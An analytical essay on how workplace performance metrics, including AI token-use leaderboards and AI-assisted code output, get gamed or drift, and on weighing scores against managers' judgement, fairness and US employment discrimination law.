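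People usually quote Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's wording, from a 1997 article on British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real relationships that depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data, rather than coincidences in the data. A proxy can therefore pass every validity test and still fail after an employer attaches a reward to it.

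Some measures stay reliable despite heavy use, so "law" is too strong a word. Campbell himself thought the American cost-of-living index had resisted distortion fairly well, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

### Why effort moves to what the employer counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model of a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. With two tasks, a simple version of what the worker gains from the job is

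α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the hours the worker spends on each task, α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates, and β is fixed pay. C is the worker's cost of effort, which depends only on total hours. The last term is the cost of uncertain pay. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the variance of the measurement error for each task, σ².

Moving an hour from task 2 to task 1 changes the worker's expected pay by α₁ − α₂ and leaves C the same. If α₁ is larger, the worker does best by spending every hour on task 1. An employer that needs both tasks must therefore reward them at the same rate. But if nobody can measure task 2, σ₂² is very large, and a bonus for it would make the worker's pay depend mostly on chance. The employer has to set α₂ to zero, and so should do the same with α₁. Fixed pay is then better than a bonus, even though task 1 is easy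 to measure. This conclusion assumes that people on fixed pay still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the employer asks.

In practice, few people would abandon the uncounted task completely. Suppose a support worker spends 20 hours a week closing tickets and 20 helping colleagues, and the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two figures, which is 20. After the employer introduces a bonus for closing tickets, the worker puts in 44 hours, 36 on tickets and 8 on helping. The time spent on tickets has risen by 80%, and the number closed has probably risen too, but the value of the work has fallen by 15%, to about 17.

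Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this reasoning to the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. This is practical only if the tasks can be separated, and a person may need to close tickets to be able to help colleagues with theirs.

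In the earlier equation for activity logs, N = W × q × s × k, people can raise their count by doing more useful work per week (q), as the employer hopes. But it is often quicker to switch to work that the system records, which raises s, or to create more entries for the same work, which raises k.

### Ranking staff by AI tokens

In 2026 some technology companies encouraged AI use by tracking how many tokens each employee used. At Meta, the leaderboard "Claudeonomics" was one employee's own project and has since closed. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it covered more than 85,000 staff and gave its top users titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and the top user 281 billion, about 400 times the workforce average. Some people left AI agents running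 for hours just to raise their numbers.

The ranking was unofficial, but staff had a reason to take it seriously. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece on tokens as a performance measure, notes that Meta's head of personnel had told employees their 2026 reviews would focus on their "AI-driven impact".

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it officially ranked staff by token use. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (May 2026) described employees using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks. One employee, quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, said there was "just so much pressure to use these tools".

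Amazon scrapped the leaderboard that same month, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026). On 27 October the company published new guidelines for its engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*, the guidelines distinguish using more tokens from delivering more value, although Amazon still expects AI to be central to software engineering.

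SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, thinks the stories about Meta and about Uber, which spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, are overstated. It blames poor incentives that it did not find at other organisations, which is a fair reason not to generalise but also supports the view that incentives caused the waste. The press reports also rely heavily on unnamed employees, and none shows what share of the tokens was useless. Many companies have since introduced token budgets, and SemiAnalysis reports that some employees now game their Copilot subscriptions to make their allowance last longer.

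### A company that doubled its pull requests

A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before merging them into a project. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

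The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

He and colleagues made four checks for signs that developers were inflating the count:

- *Timing.* If people had simply responded to pressure, the count should have jumped soon after the announcement. It rose only about 10% at that point. Most of the increase came after each developer started using AI, and it grew over the following months.
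- *Size.* Splitting work into pieces would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61.
- *Type.* New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so the extra ones were not mainly routine maintenance.
- *Hours.* Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

These checks make large-scale deliberate gaming unlikely. The check on size is the weakest, because AI tools make it easy to produce many lines of code, so a longer pull request need not contain more useful work. He and his colleagues acknowledge that none of the checks measures what the extra code achieved.

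A manager who looked only at the number of merged pull requests would also have missed a change in how the company checked its code. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, and the change may prove harmless.

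In the same data, token use was a very poor guide to how much output had grown, even though the company's target was output rather than tokens. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on tokens for Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

### From code to finished software

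In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the process, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

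| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

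They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a stage of production depends equally on code, A, and human effort, H, its output Y is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With A and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises it to only 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it to 1.26.

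The researchers could not measure quality directly, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use. Some benefits may also take longer to appear. But a manager who used commits to measure output would conclude that it had nearly tripled, when releases had risen by 30%. Most of these developers presumably had no target for commits, so a count can become a poor measure of output when the tools change, even if nobody tries to manipulate it.

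Releases are closer than commits to what a software company wants, but they are hard to use for scoring individuals. They happen much less often, so release counts are noisy, and a whole team usually contributes to each one. An employer may have to choose between a measure it can assign to one person and one that reflects useful results.

### Does monitoring improve performance?

Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, reviewed the research in 2025 and found little sign that electronic monitoring improves performance. In Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), he says that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume".

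A small average effect can hide larger ones in opposite directions. Monitoring might make some people idle less but lead others to neglect work that the system does not record. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that rewarding a count works best when the count covers nearly the whole job. Rewarding counts may therefore help a data-entry firm that checks for errors, but probably not a hospice.

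The software company is the strongest case here for setting a target, because output doubled on the measure it chose. He and colleagues attribute most of the increase to growing use of AI. They treat the target as encouragement to adopt the tools, and could not separate its direct effect from other company-wide changes at the time. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so they regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

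Even if monitoring leaves output unchanged, it can affect how people feel about their work. The Amazon employee complained of pressure, and at the software company the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These two cases don't show how much stress monitoring causes on average, but an employer that tracks only output would miss any stress it causes.

### Why this is a question of fairness

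People differ in how easily they can inflate the counts used to score them, so inflation adds a new error that may be larger for some groups than for others. If everyone inflated a count by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose groups A and B perform equally well, with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Half of A but only a tenth of B then learn a trick that adds 10 points to their scores, perhaps because A's members talk more to the people who built the system. If the groups are the same size and the employer lays off the lowest-scoring tenth of all staff, about 7.7% of A and 12.4% of B lose their jobs. In either group, the chance of being laid off is 13.6% for someone who does not use the trick and 1.8% for someone who does.

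Time is one source of such differences, and money can be another. A parent who collects a child at five cannot easily add an hour of visible activity in the evening. The Huxiu article cites a friend of its author as saying that some Chinese companies expect staff to pay for their own AI subscriptions, which can cost up to 2,000 yuan a month. If those companies also rank people by AI use, they favour staff who can afford more of it.

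Programmers' experience can affect both how much they use AI and how much they benefit from it. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. Ranking programmers by AI use would have favoured the group that gained less. However, the data end in 2024, before today's coding agents, and He and colleagues found no significant differences in the gain between levels of engineer.

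The kind of work a person does also matters. In He and colleagues' data, adopting AI raised pull requests by about 44% in projects created since 2022 and by about 12% in older projects, though the latter rise was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An employer that ranked programmers by growth in their pull requests would penalise those who maintain old systems and those who spend more time reviewing the extra code their colleagues produce.

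How safely a worker can ignore a score is hard to measure. A senior employee with a secure job can ignore a leaderboard and keep training new staff, but someone whose visa depends on the job, or who has just returned from leave, may not dare to. The people with the least security may therefore have to choose between doing the job properly and protecting their score.

Clients can suffer as well. Campbell described employment offices that judged their staff by how many job seekers they placed in work. The staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

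### How to notice that a count has drifted

An organisation should record how a count relates to results before it attaches any reward to the count, so that it has a baseline as it tracks both over time. A software firm, for example, might calculate commits per release. In Demirer and colleagues' estimates, that ratio more than doubled, since commits rose to 2.8 times their former level and releases to 1.3 times. A rising ratio shows that the count no longer relates to results as it did before, though it doesn't prove that anyone is cheating.

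The independent result must come from a different source. If managers can see the leaderboard when they rate their staff, their ratings may rise with it. Repeating a reference sample each year avoids this, provided the assessors don't know anyone's score. If true performance has a standard deviation of 10 and random error has one of 5, the score has a correlation of 0.89 with true performance. If people then inflate their scores by differing amounts, unrelated to performance and with a standard deviation of 15, that correlation falls to 0.53. The score's correlation with assessors' ratings might fall from 0.60 to 0.36. With 100 people in each sample, a change that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

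The four checks in He et al. are also useful in other settings. A support desk can check whether the number of replies jumped in the week it announced a bonus, whether messages became shorter, and whether staff now take the easiest cases first. It should make these comparisons separately for different groups and types of work, since a stable average could hide a large rise among the people who know how to raise their counts.

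Results that improve only during measurement are another warning. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's investigation of English hospitals that had to see emergency patients within four hours. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government measured waiting times. They also left patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the limit. Checking at unannounced times would have exposed the extra staffing. Finding the ambulance queues required measuring the wait from the patient's arrival at the hospital, before the official clock started.

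## Deciding whether to use the score instead of human judgement

An employer that drops its score because of errors still has to decide whom to promote, train or lay off, and managers will usually make those decisions themselves. The best defence of an imperfect score is that a manager's judgement is also a proxy, and may be a worse one. Managers see only part of what each person does, forget some of it, and turn the rest into a rating using a method nobody has written down.

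### How much of a rating reflects the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) estimated how much a rating depends on who gives it. The study used two sets of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. With seven raters per person, the researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from what was peculiar to each rater.

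Raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in the first set of ratings and 53% in the second. The performance of the person they were rating accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. If 21% of the variation reflects performance, a single rating has a correlation of about 0.46 with performance. The average of seven ratings would have a correlation of about 0.8 if the raters' errors were independent, so an employer that distrusts its managers' ratings could ask more people to rate each employee.

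These ratings were meant to help managers develop, and ratings used to decide pay may behave differently. Raters can also disagree because they see different parts of the job. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may hold different but equally valid views of a person's performance. Scullen and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, but *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes that finding. Two bosses may also see different work, so the 62% is better read as an upper limit on raters' bias than as an estimate of it.

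Promotion often depends on a rating of "potential", meaning how well a manager expects someone to do in a bigger job. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied about 30,000 management-track employees at a large American retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men but substantially lower potential ratings. Women went on to outperform men with the same potential ratings, so the ratings underpredicted women's performance. In a 2025 summary, Benson and colleagues attribute about half of the gender gap in promotions to these ratings. They suggest the causes are stereotyping and "strategic retention", which presumably means rating people highly to keep them.

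Managers' ratings may be much less biased at other employers. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) examined 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company. Men received slightly higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible, and the ratings had a similar relationship to promotion for both sexes. The gaps varied with a department's gender mix. An employer therefore has to check its own managers' ratings, just as it would check a score.

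### Formulas against experts

For decades, psychologists have compared *mechanical* prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts about a person, with *clinical* prediction, in which an expert combines them by judgement. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that the formula usually did at least as well as the expert. A later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), covered 56 years of this research and found a modest average advantage for formulas.

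Using a score can bring large gains when experts are inconsistent. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others of American judges' decisions to jail people before trial. Following an algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

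The formula does not need to be complicated. Dressel and Farid found that a model with two inputs predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. COMPAS also did no better than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Much of a formula's advantage probably comes from treating the same facts the same way every time, and an employer can achieve that consistency with a short scorecard that a manager adds up by hand.

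Most of these comparisons judge the expert and the formula by the same recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, a formula that beats the expert has only been shown to predict the proxy better.

### Whether a biased score is easier to repair

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies that he co-wrote. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This took months of answering advertisements and setting up voicemail boxes, and it showed only an average bias and did not identify any particular firm as responsible. In the other, on the hospital algorithm, he and his colleagues could find the bias by analysing stored records.

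Bias was also easier to correct in the algorithm than in people. The algorithm's maker helped to correct most of it, whereas Mullainathan thinks training managers to avoid unconscious bias has a modest effect at best. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan add that using an algorithm forces an organisation to be specific about its aims, which makes trade-offs between them easier to see.

Mullainathan's argument is convincing where outsiders have access to the system. But the Houston teachers' expert had some access and still could not reproduce the scores. Mullainathan is optimistic only if there is "proper regulation", including stored data and trained auditors, which he thought the United States lacked.

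Finding the error can also be harder than he suggests. He likens the hospital study to asking an algorithm what it would do with each patient, hundreds of thousands of times. But those answers would not have exposed the poor label without separate medical records. An employer with an equally good reference measure could also use it to find bias in managers' ratings. The clearer advantage of a score is that one correction applies to everyone, whereas an employer has to persuade its managers one at a time.

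### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to *predictive optimization*, which means using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. A model that ranks applicants by how well they will perform fits this definition. Some of the same objections apply to a count of emails, although it falls outside the definition because it makes no prediction.

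Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and studied eight of them closely. The eight tools predict crime before trial, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. The researchers looked for seven flaws in each tool and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every one. For each flaw, the table gives an assessment of whether an employer could repair it and whether managers share it.

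| Flaw | Can an employer repair it? | Do managers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Partly, by testing what the decision changes | Yes, but they can ask why someone is struggling |
| The label differs from the construct | Partly, with a better label | Yes |
| The training data differ from the people scored | Often, by testing locally and retraining | Yes, if their experience comes from other teams |
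| People's futures are hard to predict | Only slightly | Yes |
| Errors differ between groups | Partly | Yes |
| People cannot challenge the result | Yes, at a cost | Sometimes |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Partly | Yes, by flattering the boss, for example |

The researchers argue that these flaws undermine developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. This argument applies even though managers share most of the flaws, because a vendor that promises accuracy has to deliver it. But an employer has to choose between imperfect methods, so it needs to know how large each flaw is. The study mostly records whether a flaw is present. Its eight tools were also chosen for their importance and documentation, so they don't show how serious the flaws usually are.

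Limited predictability is the hardest flaw to repair. Wang and colleagues cite a project by Salganik and others in which machine-learning models used thousands of facts about each child in a long-running study to predict the children's later lives. The predictions were poor, and about as accurate as those of simple models with a few inputs. Better models may extract more from such data, but they cannot use facts that nobody recorded or events that have not happened yet. A manager making the same predictions faces the same limits, and may be more confident than the model.

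Epic, an American health software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A later study measured 0.63. The gap is a good reason for a buyer to test a product on its own people before relying on the vendor's figure. Because sepsis is a medical condition rather than a social outcome, the case is little evidence about whether careers are predictable.

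The flaw of unequal errors includes a mathematical limit that applies to human judgement too. Suppose a firm predicts which staff will quit within a year. In group A, 50 of 100 people will quit, and in group B, 20 of 100. The prediction identifies 60% of the quitters in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do quit:

- In group A it flags 50 people, of whom 30 quit and 20 stay. It has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people who stay, or 40%.
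- In group B it flags 20 people, of whom 12 quit and 8 stay. It has wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 people who stay, or 10%.

The prediction is equally reliable in both groups by two measures, but it is four times as likely to wrongly predict that a loyal employee will quit in group A as in the other group. A manager whose guesses were equally good would produce the same gap. The firm could equalise all three measures only if predictions were perfect or both groups quit at the same rate.

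### What is particular to automated scores

Some of the critics' objections apply to a score but not to a manager. A model that predicts who will drop out of college may give the same risk to a student who is failing and to one who plans to leave to start a company. An adviser can ask both students why they might leave, and offer tutoring only to the one who is failing. The model could use their answers as an input, but someone would have to ask them first.

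Managers can also explain their judgements, though they may do so badly or dishonestly. Wang and colleagues argue that giving people a proper explanation and appeal takes so much staff time that it removes much of the saving from automation. They point to the Netherlands, where an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and many of them had no effective way to correct the data. An employer comparing costs should therefore include the hours that appeals will take.

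The historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), accepts measurement as an aid to judgement but complains that organisations replace judgement based on experience with standard measures and then attach rewards to them. His objection is strongest for work such as mentoring, which experienced colleagues can recognise but a log cannot record. Scullen and colleagues' findings weaken it where the "experience" is one boss's general impression.

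In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil worries about scale. Suppose a good candidate applies to five employers, and each one wrongly rejects such candidates 30% of the time. If five managers make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject the candidate is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five employers use the same hiring tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30%. Managers' mistakes are not fully independent, since many managers may share the same prejudice, as the résumé study suggests, but no single manager can shut a person out of a whole industry.

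Bias audits of hiring tools can also distract from whether the tools predict job performance. A tool that scored people at random would pass many bias audits, because it would select every group at about the same rate. Narayanan writes that vendors advertise their bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of its product's predictions. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses.

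Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, so the people affected should not have to prove harm. They ask for more justification when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Requiring developers to justify a system in this way seems reasonable for dismissals but would be excessive for a tool that suggests optional training courses.

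### Questions to ask before building anything

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose questions for deciding whether a tool should exist. They think ordinary checklists start too late, because a team that asks whether it has completed every step before release has already assumed it will release something. In their view, a justified tool must at least be valid, reliable over time, and consistent with the values of the people it affects. They concentrate on validity because it is hard to say whether a score is fair before knowing what it measures.

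Their most useful question is what the organisation would ask an oracle that knew the future. Suppose a firm wants a model to help choose team leaders. Going through the main parts of their outline might produce these answers:

- *The decision.* The firm promotes 20 people a year, and a wrong choice affects a whole team.
- *The oracle's answer.* It would reveal which candidates would lead well two years from now.
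- *The available outcome.* The firm has managers' ratings of past team leaders. These are probably furthest from the oracle's answer for leaders of remote teams, whom managers seldom see, and they don't exist for people the firm never promoted.
- *The inputs.* Having trained new staff could plausibly make someone a better leader. Sending email at night has no obvious connection.
- *The people.* The records cover 2019 to 2025, and the firm has since reorganised its teams around AI agents.
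- *The benefit.* The model might notice good candidates whom no manager has proposed.

These answers don't settle whether to use the score, because the outline sets no threshold for acceptable answers. Coston and colleagues present it as a sketch that still needs testing with practitioners, and say good answers would not be enough to justify a tool. But writing the answers down makes a bad one harder to overlook. The firm in this example has no outcome data for the people it hopes to discover, so it would do better to give some of them a trial as team leaders before training a model.

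### A person deciding with the score in view

Many organisations keep the score but let a person make the final decision. This works only if the person can recognise the score's mistakes, and the evidence that people can do so is mixed. The doctors who reviewed the hospital algorithm's suggestions did little to correct its racial bias. Narayanan describes a study by Angelova and others in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. Those judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked.

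Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score based on public records to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. Staff who saw the scores reduced the gap to 9 points. De-Arteaga and others found that when a fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow them. Staff also had the caller's account, a separate source of information.

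In experiments, some people defer to a computer's advice even when they have evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. But Dietvorst and others found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than they were. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and others combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Working together tended to help when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

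Accuracy figures don't capture the good reasons people can have for overriding a score. Judges often overrode risk scores for young defendants because they considered young people less to blame. But discretion can also lead to unequal results even when the score is even-handed. In Kentucky, a risk tool led to more releases for white defendants than for Black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

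An employer can test its reviewers by counting how many of their overrides correct a mistake and how many create one. Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no decision for 80 people out of 100, and a manager reverses 20 of those 100 decisions. If 8 reversals correct a mistake and 12 create one, 76 decisions end up right, four fewer than without the manager. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A manager who never overrides the score leaves its accuracy unchanged and corrects none of its mistakes.

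It helps to collect the manager's rating before showing them the score, so that the score doesn't influence it. Suppose a system scores someone 12 points too low because it misses their work with clients, while the manager knows about that work and would rate them accurately. Averaging the score and the manager's rating leaves an error of 6 points. If the manager sees the score first and moves three-quarters of the way towards it, their rating is 9 points too low and the average is 10.5 points too low.

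Reviewers also need time and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor describe vendors that promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. A manager with two minutes per case cannot meet that requirement.

### When AI drafts the manager's review

Comparing a score with a human rating has become harder because AI may have helped produce the rating. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported that a third of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% said they had used it to draft or revise a review. The questions were worded differently, so the apparent fall may not be real.

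The value of comparing an activity score with an AI-assisted review depends on where the review's content comes from. If a manager decides on a rating, writes notes and asks an AI to improve the prose, the judgement is still largely the manager's. But if the AI drafts the review from messages, commits and calendar entries, the review will have the same gaps as the score. A person who mentors colleagues face to face will do badly in both, and the agreement between them will look like evidence that the score is accurate.

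AI drafts could also make ratings more consistent, for example if every manager has to enter the same kinds of evidence, and this might reduce the large differences between individual raters that Scullen and colleagues found. But if hundreds of managers accept drafts from one model, they may all make the same error, and averaging more managers' ratings would not remove it. An employer can protect the comparison between the score and human judgement by having managers record a rating and their reasons before they open the drafting tool, and by keeping a list of the data the tool used.

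### A procedure for deciding

The employer should compare the score, the managers' ratings and the two combined on the same people, using a reference sample like the one described earlier. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and perform equally well, with a standard deviation of 10, and trained assessors find the errors below. The last two columns show what would happen if the employer laid off the lowest-rated tenth of all staff, assuming that errors are normally distributed and that the managers' errors are independent of the score's.

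| Method | Average error, A | Average error, B | Spread of errors | Laid off, A | Laid off, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −1 | −6 | 10 | 7% | 13% |
| Manager alone | +1 | −1 | 14 | 9% | 11% |
| Average of the two | 0 | −3.5 | 8.6 | 8% | 12% |

The managers treat the groups most equally but are the least accurate about individuals. Averaging gives the smallest spread of errors but keeps part of the score's bias against B. How much accuracy to give up for equality is a value judgement, but the employer may not have to make it. If it repaired the recording so that the score's average error for B was also −1, the average of the two would lay off about 9% of A and 11% of B and keep the smaller spread of errors. If it couldn't repair the recording, the managers alone would be the safer choice for layoffs, preferably with several raters per person to reduce the noise.

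The next consideration is what a mistake costs and whether anyone can correct it in time. Someone who wrongly misses a training course can take it next year, while someone who wrongly loses a job may also lose health insurance or a visa. Before using a score in a layoff, the employer should try a correction from start to finish: an employee sees the data, reports a missing project, and gets a new score before the decision takes effect. If that takes three months and the layoff takes two weeks, the appeal exists only on paper. (Some people also have legal rights to human review.)

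A score too weak to rank individuals may still show that a department is overloaded, because random errors largely average out across a team, although shared errors remain. Employees could also use their own figures for coaching, such as to see how much of the week goes on meetings, and they have little reason to inflate a number that only they can see. The employer has to keep to that purpose, because basing a later layoff on the same records would mean using them to judge individuals, which it had already decided against.

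Sometimes it is better not to rank people at all. Wang and colleagues suggest using simple categories instead, as the American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines did when it gave early priority to healthcare workers and older people. People could understand the rules, argue about them and plan ahead. An employer could similarly offer a management course to everyone who has led a project for a year. But categories are crude, and well-organised groups may push for rules that favour their members.

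Another option is a partial lottery. If 120 people meet the standard for 30 places on the course, and nothing reliably predicts which of them would benefit most, drawing names gives each a one-in-four chance. The employer can also learn from the draw by later comparing similar people who did and did not take the course. Lotteries are better suited to allocating scarce opportunities than to deciding punishments or dismissals. The employer could instead spend the money for a model on extra places. Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access can do more good than improving the selection.

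An employer should not measure individuals when a mistake would be serious and no reference measure would reveal it. It also should not do so when the data are more sensitive than the decision warrants, such as when it infers depression from phone data to plan a wellbeing programme. If it would offer the programme to everyone whatever the scores, it has no reason to collect them.

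## What the law requires and how a person can contest a score

American discrimination law mostly works after an employer's decision, when people who have lost a job or promotion challenge the score behind it. European law gives people more rights to see their data and have someone review a decision, and it bans a few uses of scores.

### Disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to requirements that looked neutral. Duke Power used a high-school education and a pass in a general intelligence test as proxies for the ability to do a job, and required people to have one or the other. These requirements excluded more Black people than white people, and the company had no evidence that either was "significantly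 related to successful job performance". The Court held that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate.

Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
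2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

In the earlier layoff, the system missed five points' worth of work for everyone in group B, so B's layoff rate was 21% and A's was 10%. If the groups were men and women, the women would first have to show that the score caused the gap, rather than, say, the closure of one department. The employer would then have to defend the score as a measure of the job. If it did, the women could propose recording client visits as well, and a reference sample could show that the corrected score was at least as accurate.

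An unequal result is not unlawful in itself. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, gives the legal test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows, 2026, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). This is close to asking whether the device has construct validity.

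### Validity evidence as a defence

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which three other federal agencies adopted, explain how an employer can prove that a measure is related to the job. A procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group normally counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The Guidelines cover demotion and retention as well as hiring and promotion, so they apply to a score used to decide who is laid off.

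Employers can offer evidence that the score predicts or correlates with important parts of job performance, that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. A typing test for a typist could qualify as a sample of the work. A keystroke count presented as a measure of "leadership" or "judgement" could not qualify on that basis alone, because the Guidelines rule out work-sample evidence for traits.

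A correlation usually has to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and whether it is depends heavily on how many people the employer tests. The correlation of 0.2 in the earlier example, between a firm's email score and ratings of finished work, would not be significant with 60 people but would just pass with 100. With 2,000 people, even a correlation of 0.05 would pass, although the score would account for only 0.25 per cent of the variation in ratings. Under the Guidelines, a score that has a low correlation in a large study and a large adverse impact is therefore subject to close review.

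The Guidelines also address several problems described earlier. Employers must keep the score from influencing the ratings they use to check it, and must examine those ratings for bias. Evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking people. A measure may also be unfair if one group scores lower without performing worse, and large employers should generally investigate this.

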